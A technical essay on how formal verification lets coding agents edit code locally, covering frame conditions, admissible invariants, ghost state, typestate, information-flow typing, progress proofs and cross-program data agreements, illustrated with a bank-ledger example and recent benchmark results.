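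Frame conditions also extend the rules for safe edits. If an agent rewrites `deposit` so that it modifies less state, existing callers' proofs remain valid. If the new body also changes a shared list of customers, the agent has to add that list to the `modifies` clause and the verifier has to recheck every caller, even if `deposit` returns the same values and stores the same balances as before. When agents work in parallel, the wider clause reveals a conflict that neither agent would see in its own copy of the code.

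An agent can safely ignore code it hasn't read only if something enforces the frame condition, because a comment listing what `deposit` changes may be out of date.

A frame condition also doesn't specify what an agent's own edit should preserve. The faulty `close` could have an accurate clause, `modifies balances`, and still leave the total wrong. But the clause makes the mistake easier to find. Because `total` isn't listed, a verifier can infer that it is still 100 after the call. If the contract also states that the other balances are unchanged, the verifier can work out that the total is now 20 too high.

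### How well models write these specifications

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on VeriFast, a verifier for C that uses separation logic. Besides a contract, the programmer must give VeriFast annotations that track which memory the code owns at each point, and facts about loops and linked structures. One 16-line function that adds an item to a list needed 34 lines of these annotations and facts.

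The researchers took 303 functions from 60 small programs and described each function's behaviour in three ways, from plain English to a nearly complete formal contract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all far behind current models, each made one attempt at every version, with no chance to correct errors. VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 results (31.4%). Gemini did best, with 44.2% verified when it had the fullest contracts.

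The models succeeded on 51.2% of functions with simple uses of the heap, but on only 12.3% of those with concurrency and 11.4% of those with loops. Fan and colleagues corrected 354 failed results by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. The models mostly got the functions' behavior right but failed at the routine details of the proofs. About half of the errors were failures to show that the code had the memory it needed at some point in the proof. Only 6% were logical errors, such as a loop invariant too weak to prove the result.

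Bookkeeping errors are a good target for automatic help. Fan and colleagues found that an existing VeriFast feature could fix 39.4% of the errors in one common type of annotation. Letting the agent try again with the verifier's messages would probably help too, as it did in Faria and colleagues' Dafny experiments. I expect a current agent with such feedback to do much better than 31.4%, but the study doesn't show how much better.

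Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, report a much higher figure for Spec-Agent, which writes contracts for existing C++ code:

1. Spec-Agent examines a function and chooses a logic for its contract. Loops call for statements about every item in a collection, and use of the heap calls for separation logic.
2. A model writes a precondition and postcondition from the code and its documentation.
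3. Spec-Agent turns the contract into run-time checks and runs the function on many generated inputs, a method called fuzzing.
4. If an input violates the contract, the model receives that input and tries again. Most of the gains came in the first five attempts, and they levelled off by about twenty.

The researchers tested Spec-Agent on two open-source projects from their employer, Bloomberg, which together have over four million lines of code. With its best model, Spec-Agent produced valid contracts for 85.87% of 651 functions in BDE, a general-purpose library, and 77.73% of 508 functions in BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached 81.48% and 66.69%, and cost about ten times as much on BDE.

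The studies measured different things, so comparing 85% with 31.4% does not show that models had nearly mastered separation logic.

| | VeriFast study | Spec-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Complete a specification and the annotations for its proof | Write a contract that fits existing code |
| Successful if | VeriFast proves the function | Fuzzing finds no violation |
| Attempts | One | Repeated, with feedback |
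| Functions | 303, from small C programs | 1,159, from two large C++ projects |
| Use of separation logic | Throughout | In a minority of contracts |

Some valid contracts in the second study were trivial, meaning that they allowed any behaviour. With the best model, these made up 5.84% of the valid contracts for BDE and 16.94% of those for BlazingMQ. The four million lines are the size of the projects, but most of the functions that received contracts were between 5 and 14 lines long. Working on short functions in a huge project is still a realistic test of an agent with a partial view.

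The difference in logic matters most for frame conditions. Another model did almost as well on BDE, but only 65 of its 554 valid contracts used separation logic. Even for those, the run-time checks examine only the cells that the contract names, so they would pass a function that also changed another cell. A `deposit` that took 5 from Ben could satisfy a contract that mentioned only Ana's balance and the total, whereas VeriFast would reject the function for accessing memory it didn't own.

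## When local checks are enough to preserve a global invariant

An agent can learn from a contract with a frame condition what a procedure changes, but not which invariants in other files depend on that data. *Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) describes a bank account that stores a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance. The account's invariant is that the balance equals total deposits minus total withdrawals, and every procedure in the account's class preserves it. But another object holds a reference to the list of deposits and adds an entry of 80. No procedure has broken an invariant of its own class, yet the account's balance is now 80 too low.

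If a verifier rechecks every invariant in the program after every step, each check depends on the whole program. Rechecking only the invariants of the objects that changed takes much less work, but Meyer's example shows that it can miss an error. *Local Verification of Global Invariants in Concurrent Programs* (Cohen, Moskal and colleagues, 2010) gives a condition on the invariants under which this smaller check misses no errors.

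### The admissibility theorem

In this model, an object is a collection of related data, such as one account, and a step takes the program from one state to the next. Each object has a two-state invariant, which is a condition on the states before and after a step, such as the rule that a log only grows. An ordinary invariant, such as "the total equals the sum of the balances", is a two-state invariant that doesn't mention the earlier state.

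The theorem rests on these definitions:

- A step is **safe** if every object's invariant holds over it. A state is safe if the step from that state to itself, in which nothing changes, is safe.
- A step is **legal** if the invariant of every object *that it changes* holds over it.
- An invariant is **stable** if no legal step from a safe state can break it.
- An invariant is **reflexive** if, whenever it holds over a step from *s* to *s′*, it also holds over the step from *s′* to itself.
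- An invariant is **admissible** if it is both stable and reflexive.

For example, the invariant "the counter is higher than before" isn't reflexive. It holds over a step from 10 to 12, but not over a step that leaves the counter at 12.

By the theorem, if every invariant is admissible and a program starts in a safe state and takes only legal steps, then every step it takes and every state it reaches is safe.

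The proof considers the program one step at a time. The first step is legal and starts from a safe state. Because the invariants are all stable, they hold over this step, including those of objects the step didn't change, so the step is safe. Because the invariants are all reflexive, they still hold if nothing further changes, so the new state is safe too. The next step therefore starts from a safe state, and the same argument applies to it.

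Cohen and colleagues call the proof trivial, given the definitions. The theorem is useful because it splits the checking into two local parts. To check that an invariant is admissible, a verifier needs that invariant and the invariants of the objects it refers to, but none of the program's procedures. To check that a procedure takes only legal steps, the verifier needs the procedure, the contracts of any procedures it calls, and the invariants of the objects involved. When an agent edits a procedure and leaves the invariants alone, only that procedure needs to be checked again.

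### A counter that rises by two

Cohen and colleagues illustrate admissibility with a counter. Its invariant is that a step either leaves its value, *n*, unchanged or raises it by exactly two. Three other objects depend on the counter. Suppose a step raises *n* from 10 to 12:

| Object | Invariant | When *n* is 10 | When *n* is 12 | Admissible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity reader, storing "even" | *n* has the stored parity | True | True | Yes |
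| Lower bound, storing 4 | *n* is at least the stored value | True | True | Yes |
| Upper bound, storing 11 | *n* is at most the stored value | True | False | No |

The step is legal because it changes only the counter and satisfies the counter's invariant. Adding two never turns an even number odd or takes a number below its lower bound, so no legal change to the counter can break the parity or lower-bound invariant. If a step changes the parity reader or the lower bound itself, the verifier checks that object's invariant directly. The upper-bound invariant is inadmissible because a legal step can take *n* past 11 without changing the object that stores that bound.

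An inadmissible invariant can still be true in every run. If the upper bound were 20 and the program raised the counter only once, *n* would never exceed the bound. But to prove this, a verifier would have to find every place in the program that raises the counter, and the method is designed to avoid that search.

Whether an invariant is admissible also depends on the invariants of other objects. Suppose an agent relaxes the counter's rule so that *n* may also rise by one. The parity reader's invariant is then no longer admissible, though the lower bound still is. The verifier detects the problem by rechecking the invariants that refer to the counter, even if the agent never opened the parity reader's file. It must also recheck any procedure that relied on the old rule.

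### Repairing the upper bound

To make the upper bound admissible, Cohen and colleagues give the counter a reference to the upper bound. The counter's invariant now also requires that this reference never change and that any step that changes *n* satisfy the upper bound's invariant. The upper bound's invariant now also requires that its counter refer back to it.

No legal step from a safe state can now break the upper bound's invariant. If a step changes the upper bound, the verifier checks that invariant directly. If a step changes *n*, the counter's invariant requires the upper bound's invariant to hold. No other step changes anything the upper bound's invariant depends on. Raising the counter from 10 to 12 with an upper bound of 11 is therefore illegal, and the verifier rejects any procedure that could do it.

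The same repair works for any invariant, by adding a reference to it in the invariant of every object it depends on. Invariants may then refer to one another in a circle. A badly designed circle can produce a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes the proof fail but does not cause an error to be missed.

### The ledger with back-references

Suppose the ledger stores each account as a separate object, and the set of accounts is part of the ledger object. Below, `holds(ledger)` means that the ledger's invariant holds over the same step.

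```java
class Account {
    int balance;
    Ledger ledger;
    // invariant ledger == old(ledger)
    // invariant balance == old(balance) || holds(ledger)
}

class Ledger {
    Set<Account> accounts;
    int total;
    // invariant for every a in accounts, a.ledger == this
    // invariant total == sum of a.balance over accounts
}
```

Without the two invariants in `Account`, code anywhere in the program could legally raise Cal's balance from 20 to 30 and leave the ledger's total at 100, even though the balances would then sum to 110. With the invariants, raising the balance is illegal unless the same step also raises the total to 110. The agent writing that code may never have read the `Ledger` class, but the verifier's rejection identifies the invariant that failed.

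The faulty `close` function fails verification for a simpler reason. It changes the ledger's own set of accounts, so the verifier checks the ledger's invariant directly and finds that `close` can break it.

The parity reader and the lower bound needed no back-reference, because the counter's own rule restricts its changes enough to protect them. But a rule limiting changes to an account's balance, however strict, can't keep the total correct unless it mentions the total, because the two must change together.

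### Checking one account instead of all of them

The ledger's invariant covers every account, but the verifier doesn't have to add up all the balances. Let *T* be the total and *S* the sum of the balances before a step, and suppose the step changes one balance from *b* to *b′* and the total from *T* to *T′*. The new sum is *S* − *b* + *b′*. Since the step starts from a safe state, *T* = *S*, so the new total matches the new sum exactly when

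*T′* − *T* = *b′* − *b*

If Ana deposits 10, the total rises from 100 to 110 and Ana's balance from 50 to 60, so both increase by 10. The check uses these same four numbers however many accounts the ledger has. It also relies on the frame condition that every other balance stays the same.

This reasoning is easy for a person but hard for automated provers. *Summing Up Smart Transitions* (Elad, Rain and colleagues, 2021) studies it in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold and move money. A procedure that creates *n* new coins for one account must raise that account's balance by *n*, leave all others unchanged and raise the sum of all balances by *n*. The number of accounts has no limit, and most automated provers use a logic that cannot express a sum of arbitrary length.

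One solution is to keep the sum in ghost state. Certora's *Tracking Sums*, part of the manual for a smart-contract verifier, defines a ghost sum that starts at zero. Whenever any code writes a balance, the verifier adds the new value to the ghost sum and subtracts the old one. The invariant is then an equality between two numbers, the program's stored total and the ghost sum. If a `close` function changed Cal's balance from 20 to 0 without updating the total, the ghost sum would fall to 80 and no longer equal the stored total.

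Elad and colleagues instead translate sums into a form that ordinary provers accept, which lets a prover work out how changes to individual balances affect the sum. They report that existing provers handle these translations quickly. They also show that no program can decide every question in their whole logic, although a program can do so for a small part of it, with one table of balances and no addition or comparison of sizes.

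### Opening and closing objects

The Java ledger's invariant is briefly false during each deposit. Cohen and colleagues handle this with a ghost flag that marks each object as open or closed. An object's invariant must hold over a step only if the object is closed before or after that step. `deposit` opens the ledger, changes the balance and the total, and closes the ledger. The verifier checks the invariant at the closing step. Code that relies on the invariant passes verification only if the ledger is provably closed when that code runs, so a report that ran halfway through a deposit would fail the check.

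This flag, like other ghost state, must not affect the running program, so the verifier has to check that ghost code never changes real data and always finishes. A compiler can then leave out all the ghost state and code.

Ownership uses the same flag. Each object has one owner, recorded in ghost state, and while the owner is closed, everything it owns is closed too. *Flexible Invariants Through Semantic Collaboration* (Polikarpova, Tschannen and colleagues, 2013) presents a version of this method for single-threaded programs. In that version, code can change an object only while the object is open.

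Ownership suits the original Java ledger, in which `balances` is a separate `HashMap` object. `HashMap` is a general-purpose class, so programmers can't add a back-reference to it for every program that uses it. If the ledger owns the map, any code that removes an entry must first open the ledger, and can't close it until the total matches. This also covers code that reaches the map under another name, which a search for `balances.remove` would miss. Rust's ownership rule restricts access in a similar way but doesn't check the total.

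### Sharing an object

An object can have only one owner, which is a problem when several other objects rely on it. *A Practical Verification Methodology for Concurrent Programs*, an earlier draft by Cohen, Moskal and colleagues, gives the example of a compiler that stores names in a shared table. Every expression in the program being compiled refers to a name and needs that name to stay in the table. The table's invariant is that entries never disappear or change, which makes each expression's invariant admissible as long as the table stays closed. Only one expression could keep the table closed by owning it, so each expression instead owns a handle, a ghost object that prevents anyone from opening the table while the handle is closed.

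Handles can also record facts about shared data. Suppose several threads use the counter, and one of them runs a procedure with three steps:

1. Read the counter's value into *a*.
2. Raise the counter to *a* + 2, but only if it still equals *a*.
3. Read the counter's value into *b*.

The programmer wants to prove that *a* is less than *b*. If another thread raises the counter after the first step, the second step does nothing, but the counter is still higher than *a* because it never falls. The verifier proves this without reading the other threads' code. After each step, it assumes that the shared data may have changed in any way the invariants allow. A ghost object records that the counter is at least *a* and, after the second step, at least *a* + 1. Both facts are admissible for the same reason as the lower bound.

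### Keeping a cached average up to date

The cached average from the discussion of frame conditions depends on the ledger, but its cache can't own the ledger because a program may contain several such caches. Polikarpova and colleagues give each object a ghost set of "observers", the objects whose invariants depend on it. Code that changes the ledger must first open every cache in the ledger's set, except those whose invariants provably stay true. `deposit` could then recalculate the average and close the cache, or leave the cache open. While the cache is open, code may read the average only where it has provably been recalculated. A program that decides at run time whether to recalculate needs an ordinary flag, because the ghost flag that records whether the cache is open doesn't exist in the running program.

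If an agent adds the cache and states its invariant but doesn't record the cache as an observer of the ledger, the invariant is inadmissible, and the verifier reports this before checking any procedure. Once the agent records the dependency, the verifier rechecks the procedures that change the ledger and finds those that would leave the average out of date.

However, if the agent adds the cache without stating the invariant, every check passes even though the average will be wrong after the next deposit. The admissibility check finds missing references only for invariants that someone has written.

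### Hyper-V and PikeOS

Cohen and colleagues built the method into VCC, a verifier for multithreaded C programs. They report using it to verify tens of thousands of lines of code in two commercial systems: Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, and PikeOS, an operating system for embedded devices. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C, and the project had annotated about a third of them by 2010.

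For Hyper-V, VCC made 152 admissibility checks, which took 15 seconds each on average and never more than 50. It also checked 367 functions, half of them in less than 13 seconds each, though the slowest took 43 minutes. The full set finished in under two hours on an eight-core machine. An agent could therefore get a result for most functions within seconds of an edit, even on hardware from 2010.

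The project did not prove that Hyper-V as a whole was correct. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* reports that when the project ended in 2010, the team had verified crucial and tricky parts of the code but had no overall theory of the system's correctness, even on paper. For example, VCC assumed that memory behaves in an orderly way, but this was true only if Hyper-V's own code set up the memory correctly.

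### Coupling and annotation

Back-references connect classes that might otherwise be independent. Polikarpova and colleagues describe a master clock that can tick forward or reset to zero, and local clocks that must never run ahead of it. In one earlier method, the verifier needed the local clocks' full invariant to check the master clock, so it had to recheck the master clock whenever that invariant changed. An agent editing a local clock could therefore create work in the master clock's file, which it had no other reason to open.

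An update guard, a condition under which a change can't break observers' invariants, loosens this connection. Here the guard is that the master's time goes up. A tick satisfies it, so the verifier can check the tick without any information about the local clocks. Before a reset, which doesn't satisfy the guard, the code must open the local clocks, and they stay unusable until they synchronise. In Polikarpova and colleagues' method, the guard belongs to the master clock's class, and programmers can add new kinds of observers without changing that class.

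Another drawback is the extra text these methods require. VCC needed about one line of annotation for each line of code. Polikarpova and colleagues tested their method on six small problems, chosen because their objects depend on one another in awkward ways, and needed 1.5 to 6 times as much specification as code.

Meyer objects that much of this text exists only to satisfy the verifier. For the bank account, Meyer instead proposes letting only the account's class use the operations that change the list's total, and stopping that class from passing the list to other accounts. This needs no new annotations, but Meyer presents it without an implementation or a proof that it is sound.

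### Why local proofs sometimes need extra state

Some true properties have no local proof until someone adds extra state to the program. *Local Proofs for Global Safety Properties* (Ariel Cohen and Namjoshi, 2009) gives an example with two processes and a critical section, which is code that only one process may run at a time. The processes share a variable *x* that starts at 1. To enter, a process waits until *x* is 1 and sets it to 0. When it leaves, it sets *x* back to 1. The two processes can never be in the critical section at the same time.

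In a local proof, each process has its own assertion, which may mention *x* and that process's position but not the other's. The natural assertion for process 1 is "if process 1 is inside, *x* is 0", with a matching one for process 2. But both assertions are true if both processes are inside and *x* is 0, so they don't rule out the state that the proof must exclude. From that state, process 2 could leave and set *x* to 1 while process 1 was still inside, which would make process 1's assertion false. The proof therefore fails, even though the program never reaches that state. Cohen and Namjoshi show that no other choice of local assertions works.

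The fix is to add a variable, `last`, that records which process entered most recently. Process 1 is inside exactly when *x* is 0 and `last` is 1, and process 2 exactly when *x* is 0 and `last` is 2. They can't both be inside, because `last` can't have two values at once. The program never uses `last` to decide anything, so erasing it afterwards doesn't change what the program does.

Cohen and Namjoshi credit the computer scientists Owicki and Gries with showing that extra variables of this kind can always fill such gaps. Leslie Lamport independently showed that making every process's private data visible to the others also works, but that gives up most of the benefit of a local proof. An agent that had to read the whole program would similarly lose most of the benefit of checking locally.

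Cohen and Namjoshi's algorithm starts with purely local assertions and tries to prove the property. If that fails, it usually makes a few facts about the processes' private data visible and tries again, until it finds a proof or a real error. In the example, it succeeded on the third attempt, after exposing four facts about where the two processes were in their code.

The algorithm always finishes, but it applies only to programs with finitely many states, and it may make more facts visible than the proof needs. A ledger with no limit on the number of accounts or the size of balances has infinitely many states, so a person or an agent has to come up with the extra state, such as a ghost sum.

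## Which kinds of invariant can be checked locally

A ghost sum works for the ledger because one number replaces a list of accounts of any length. An agent editing `close` needs that number, the closing account's balance and the rule that connects them, and can ignore every other account. Whether a property suits local checking depends on whether each module's contribution to it can be stated briefly enough to fit in the next editor's context.

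The table sorts properties by what that statement would contain. A few are not strictly invariants, but programmers still want agents to preserve them.

| Kind of property | Example | What the next editor needs | Remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data types | Balances are whole cents | The declared type | Relations between values need something more |
| Sums, counts, uniqueness | No two accounts share a number | A running sum or an index | Extra state to maintain |
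| Order of operations | No deposits after closing | The state before and after each call | Limits on aliasing |
| Access control | Only managers close accounts | The permission each call requires | Trust in the code that grants permissions |
| Information flow | Customers can't detect a fraud review | A secrecy level for each input and output | Rejection of some safe programs |
| Progress | Every payment eventually goes through | A measure that falls, and assumptions about other components | Dependence on scheduling |
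| Time and memory | A deposit takes at most 200 milliseconds | Each module's share | Wasted slack and uncertain worst cases |
| Agreements between programs | Writer and reader both use cents | A shared description of the data | No single verifier covers both sides |
| Unwritten properties | Whether an account holding money may close | A statement that doesn't exist yet | Somebody has to supply it |

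### Types, sums and uniqueness

A compiler checks type rules one use at a time. If the ledger stores balances in a `Cents` type that doesn't convert automatically to `Dollars`, the compiler rejects code anywhere in the program that adds dollars to a balance. An agent editing that code needs to see only the type's declaration. But in mainstream languages, a type expresses only what stays true for a value's whole lifetime, so it can't express that an account is currently closed or that `total` matches the balances.

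Counts work like sums in which every account contributes 1. A new account's number must differ from all the existing ones, and this can be checked locally if the ledger keeps an index from numbers to accounts, with the invariant that `index[a.number] == a` for every account `a`. If two accounts had the number 7, both would have to equal `index[7]`, so they would be the same account. An agent that writes a procedure for opening accounts therefore has to check only one entry of the index, however many accounts there are.

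The variable `last` served the same purpose for two processes sharing a critical section. Cohen and Namjoshi also found a proof without `last`, in which each assertion describes a pair of processes. The number of assertions then grows with the square of the number of processes, but this method was still faster in some of their experiments.

Some figures, such as a maximum, cannot always be updated from the old value and the balance that changed. Suppose the ledger also stores the highest balance, which is Ana's 50. If Ben's balance rises from 30 to 60, one comparison gives the new maximum. If Ana closes her account instead, her balance can be subtracted from a stored sum, but the old maximum and her balance are not enough to show that the new maximum is Ben's 30. Finding it requires either searching the remaining balances or keeping the balances in sorted order, which adds state and another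 invariant.

### The order of operations

To stop a program from depositing money into a closed account, a checker can use typestate, which adds an object's current state to its type. Each procedure then needs a one-line summary:

```text
deposit : Open -> Open
close   : Open -> Closed
```

With these lines, the checker can follow every path through a caller without reading the body of `close` or `deposit`. After a call to `close`, it records the account as closed and rejects a later call to `deposit`. If only one branch of an `if` statement closes the account, the checker must assume afterwards that it may be closed.

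Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* describes an IBM language whose compiler checked the order of operations on every execution path. To make this possible, the designers took pointers and other sources of aliasing out of programmers' direct control. Otherwise, if `a` and `b` were two names for one account and the program closed it through `a`, the compiler would still treat `b` as open. Rust programmers can get a similar check by having `close` take ownership of the account, so that the compiler rejects any later use. For C, a Frama-C plug-in turns typestate rules into annotations that Frama-C's existing tools can check.

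Coding agents need help following a library's usage rules. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) examines short programs that feed generated inputs to a library. The most common faults were calls in the wrong order, missing initialisation and incorrect cleanup, whether people or models wrote the programs. In the proposed remedy, one agent first reads the library's code, tests and two or three existing callers, and writes down the rules it finds, with a file and line number as evidence for each. Another agent then writes the program.

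Typestate can also restrict an agent's own actions. *Concordat* (2026) applies it to a customer-service agent that can cancel a reservation, change a flight or refund money. Nobody can check a model's choices in advance as a compiler checks code, so the harness enforces the order of actions at run time by withholding the tools that the current state forbids.

### Module contracts in truck software

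In 2026, researchers extended such summaries to whole C modules with VerNFR, a checker built on Frama-C. A module's contract lists the procedures it offers, the outside functions it may call, and the permitted order of both. The researchers wrote contracts for two modules from Scania trucks, one that warns the driver when steering fluid is low and one that blocks the gearbox when the engine might overspeed.

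A module contract, which lists what a module may touch, took much less work than specifying the module's behaviour. For the steering module, which has 88 lines of code, the module contract takes 35 lines and the contracts for what the code computes take 236. Specifying and verifying each module took about two weeks, of which the module contract took about a day.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o write the modules, and they report six of the results. All six compiled and passed VerNFR. Frama-C proved the behaviour of all three gearbox modules. It timed out on all three steering modules, which doesn't show that their code is wrong, although it had proved the engineers' version. A separate checker for coding rules rejected four of the six, but it also reported violations in both of the engineers' versions.

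Sonnet's modules passed the same checks with or without the module contract in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the names of the available functions were descriptive enough for the model to choose correctly. An agent might choose wrongly in a project with less descriptive names. The six passes also don't cover the order of calls to outside functions, because VerNFR doesn't check that yet. Its developers expect that rule to be the hardest to implement, since a checker has to work out every sequence of calls the code could make.

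### Access control on every path

Suppose only managers may close accounts. A reviewer could trace every path to `close` and look for a check of the user's role, but an agent might add a new path the next day. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, classify access control as a property of individual executions, since each operation either matches the requester's rights or doesn't. The program can therefore enforce it at the operation itself, by requiring a permission as an input:

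```java
void close(String name, ManagerPermission permission)
```

If only the login code can create a `ManagerPermission`, any new code that calls `close` has to get one from its caller, which has to get one from its own caller, and so on back to the login. The agent writing the new code doesn't have to know how the login works.

Java leaves loopholes, though. The agent could pass `null`, Java's empty value, or use reflection, which lets a running program bypass its own access restrictions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) closes these loopholes for agent-written code in a restricted form of Scala, a language related to Java. The compiler tracks permissions in types, forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions, and makes programmers declare where a value may be null. It also rejects code that would keep a permission after the block it was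 granted for has finished.

The guarantee depends on the compiler and on the library through which agents' code reaches files and the network. Programmers can also mark a library module as safe when the compiler can't confirm that it is, and a module wrongly marked safe could let an agent's code bypass the permissions.

### Secrets and comparisons between executions

Noninterference requires that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs. For example, a bank's program may have to hide from customers whether the bank is reviewing their accounts for fraud. No single execution shows whether the program keeps this secret, because a fee charged during a review reveals the review only if the customer would have paid a different fee without one.

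Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted executions, and a program satisfies it if all its executions are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of executions, and a program satisfies it if the full set of its executions is one of them. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so it is not an invariant of any single execution.

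The difference undermines the usual rule for safe edits, which lets an agent replace a procedure's body with any other that meets the contract. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that is free to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs that the original allowed, but it reveals the secret.

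The same could happen with the search procedure whose contract lets it return any matching position. An agent could rewrite it to return the first match for customers under review and the last match for everyone else. Every result would meet the contract, but anyone who knew the pattern could tell from the results which customers were under review.

One way to check this is to run two copies of the program on separate variables and prove that if their public inputs agree, their public outputs agree too. This turns a comparison between executions into an ordinary property of the doubled program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works with *k* copies whenever some fixed number *k* of executions is enough to expose any violation. The verifier then has to reason about all the copies together. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the many logics and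 algorithms that researchers have developed since.

Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, give a cheaper method that examines one small piece of code at a time. In its simplest form, every variable is either low (public) or high (secret), and two rules do most of the work:

- An assignment may copy low data into a high variable, but not high data into a low one.
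- If a condition depends on high data, the code it controls may not assign to any low variable.

The second rule covers leaks that involve no copying. Let `review` be a high variable that is 1 during a fraud review and 0 otherwise, and let `fee` be low:

```java
if (review == 1) fee = 1; else fee = 0;
```

Neither assignment mentions `review`, but the fee reveals it, so the checker rejects the line. The checker gives each command a type that records the lowest level the command may assign to, then uses the branches' types to check the `if` statement. A procedure's type lists the levels of its inputs and outputs and the lowest level its body may assign to. An agent calling the procedure needs only this one-line type, not the body.

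Volpano and colleagues prove that in any program the rules accept, changing the high inputs can't change the final value of a low variable, provided the program finishes. A program that loops forever only during a fraud review can still pass the check, and a customer who notices that it has hung learns about the review.

Because the rules check so locally, they reject some safe programs. For example, they reject `fee = review; fee = 0;` because of the first assignment, although the fee always ends up as 0. Many real programs must also deliberately reveal something about a secret, as a login page does when it reports a wrong password. Programmers can add an operator that converts data from one level to another, but Volpano and colleagues warn that their theorem no longer holds if the language includes such conversions. The theorem also fails if programs use random numbers, because two runs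 with the same inputs can then differ.

Odersky and colleagues use a related idea to let an agent process documents it must not disclose. The documents come in a container, and the agent's code can work on the contents only with functions that have no side effects, such as accessing files or the network. The agent can have a contract summarised, for example, but can't send its text anywhere. In their experiments, agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss in task performance.

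### Progress and termination

The ledger should also process every payment eventually. A test can't show that this requirement has been violated, because a payment that has waited a long time might still go through at the next step. Preserving invariants doesn't guarantee it either, since a program that does nothing also preserves its invariants.

The usual proof that a single loop terminates uses a ranking function, a value that falls at every step and can't fall forever. If a loop posts payments from a list of three, the number remaining falls from 3 to 0 and the loop ends. But if posting a payment can add a refund to the same list, the number might never reach 0, so the contract for the posting procedure must either forbid these additions or limit how often they happen.

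When several processes run at once, each one's progress can depend on the others. Cohen and Namjoshi (2008), in *Local Proofs for Linear-Time Properties of Concurrent Programs*, return to the two processes that share a critical section, where *x* is 0 while a process is inside and 1 otherwise. They prove that *x* is 0 infinitely often, so that some process always gets in again:

1. For each process, they build a model that keeps that process's own steps exact and replaces the other process with a summary of its effect on shared variables. Here the summary is just "*x* may become 0 or 1 at any time".
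2. They check each model for an execution that violates the property while the process with exact steps keeps moving.

The condition in the second step is necessary because the summary is loose enough to permit an execution in which the other process holds *x* at 1 forever, which the real process would never do. Ignoring executions in which the exact process stops taking steps is safe, because in any real violation at least one process keeps taking steps, and the check on that process's model would find the violation.

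For 20 processes, each with a counter irrelevant to the property, local checking took 4.6 seconds, while checking the whole system at once took over two hours. When a summary is too imprecise to prove the property, the method exposes more facts about the other processes, as it had to for the mutual exclusion algorithm.

However, the result guarantees only that *some* process gets in. One process might wait forever while the other enters repeatedly. Ruling that out requires a fairness assumption, such as that a process which keeps getting the chance to enter eventually does. Stronger fairness assumptions require the processes to share more of their private state.

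An agent therefore has to know what other components assume about the one it is editing. Suppose every component assumes that the ledger will release its lock soon, and an agent changes `deposit` to wait for a reply from another company's server while holding the lock. The balances stay correct, but if the reply never comes, every other deposit is stuck too.

Two components can also block each other if each holds one lock and waits for the other's. Programmers often prevent this by numbering the locks and requiring every procedure to take them in ascending order. A checker can enforce this order locally if each procedure's contract lists the locks it may take.

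### Dividing time and memory

Suppose a deposit must finish within 200 milliseconds. The team could allow 40 milliseconds for checking the request, 100 for updating the ledger and 60 for recording the result. If the three parts run one after another and each keeps to its limit, the deposit meets its deadline. An agent editing the ledger update needs to know only its 100-millisecond limit. A memory limit can be divided in a similar way, except that parts that run one after another and release their memory can share one allowance.

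Adding up the limits is easy, but it is hard to guarantee that each module stays within its own, because its slowest case depends on the hardware and on whatever else is running. Fixed shares also prevent one module from using time that another leaves over. If updating the ledger takes 110 milliseconds and checking the request takes 10, the deposit is well within its deadline but the ledger has exceeded its limit. Changing the shares means revisiting the limits of several modules.

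A limit on an average is harder to split into local checks than a limit on a maximum. Clarkson and Schneider show that a limit on mean response time over all executions is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Limiting every response time instead avoids comparing executions, but it rejects a program that is usually fast and very occasionally slow.

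Limits also don't help an agent decide which module to speed up. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 tasks in seven systems made of many small services. The most common failure was a change that worked correctly and obeyed the constraints but did not make the whole system faster. If a request waits for two services that run at the same time and take 80 and 120 milliseconds, halving the first one's time doesn't make the request faster, and an agent can't tell that from the first service's code.

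### Agreements between programs

A verifier for the ledger's Java code can check what the program writes to a file, but not how a reporting program in another language interprets it. So the mix-up of cents and dollars could pass both programs' checks.

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example involving oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which routes web traffic. When a session was renewed, the programs wrongly merged several cookies into one header, and logins failed. Fixing this required changing both programs, so that oauth2-proxy kept the cookies as a list and Higress sent each one separately.

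The benchmark has 171 such tasks. For each, the researchers tried every combination of old and new versions and confirmed that the desired behaviour appeared only when all the programs had changed. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58% of the tasks, and inconsistency between the programs was the most common kind of failure, at 44%. But when asked to change only one of two programs, the same model succeeded just 65% of the time, so much of the difficulty lies in making the individual changes rather than in making them agree.

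*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of half-finished work. The best agent completed 42.5% of 120 tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one project passed all its tests for the new behaviour while another did not.

The usual remedy is a schema, a shared description of the data, from which tools can generate the reading and writing code for both programs. An agent editing one program can then check its work against the schema without opening the other. But most schemas cover names and types, not meaning. If a schema defines `balance` as a whole number, one program could write it in cents and the other read it as dollars, and both would still match the schema.

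Code that no longer exists in the project can still break an agreement. The ledger may have to read files that last year's version wrote, and an agent with the entire current program in its context would not see the code that wrote them. Services also rarely update at the same moment, so a new version of one often has to work with an old version of another. The rule for changing contracts also applies here: a new reader should accept everything the old writers produced, and a new writer should produce only what the old readers accept.

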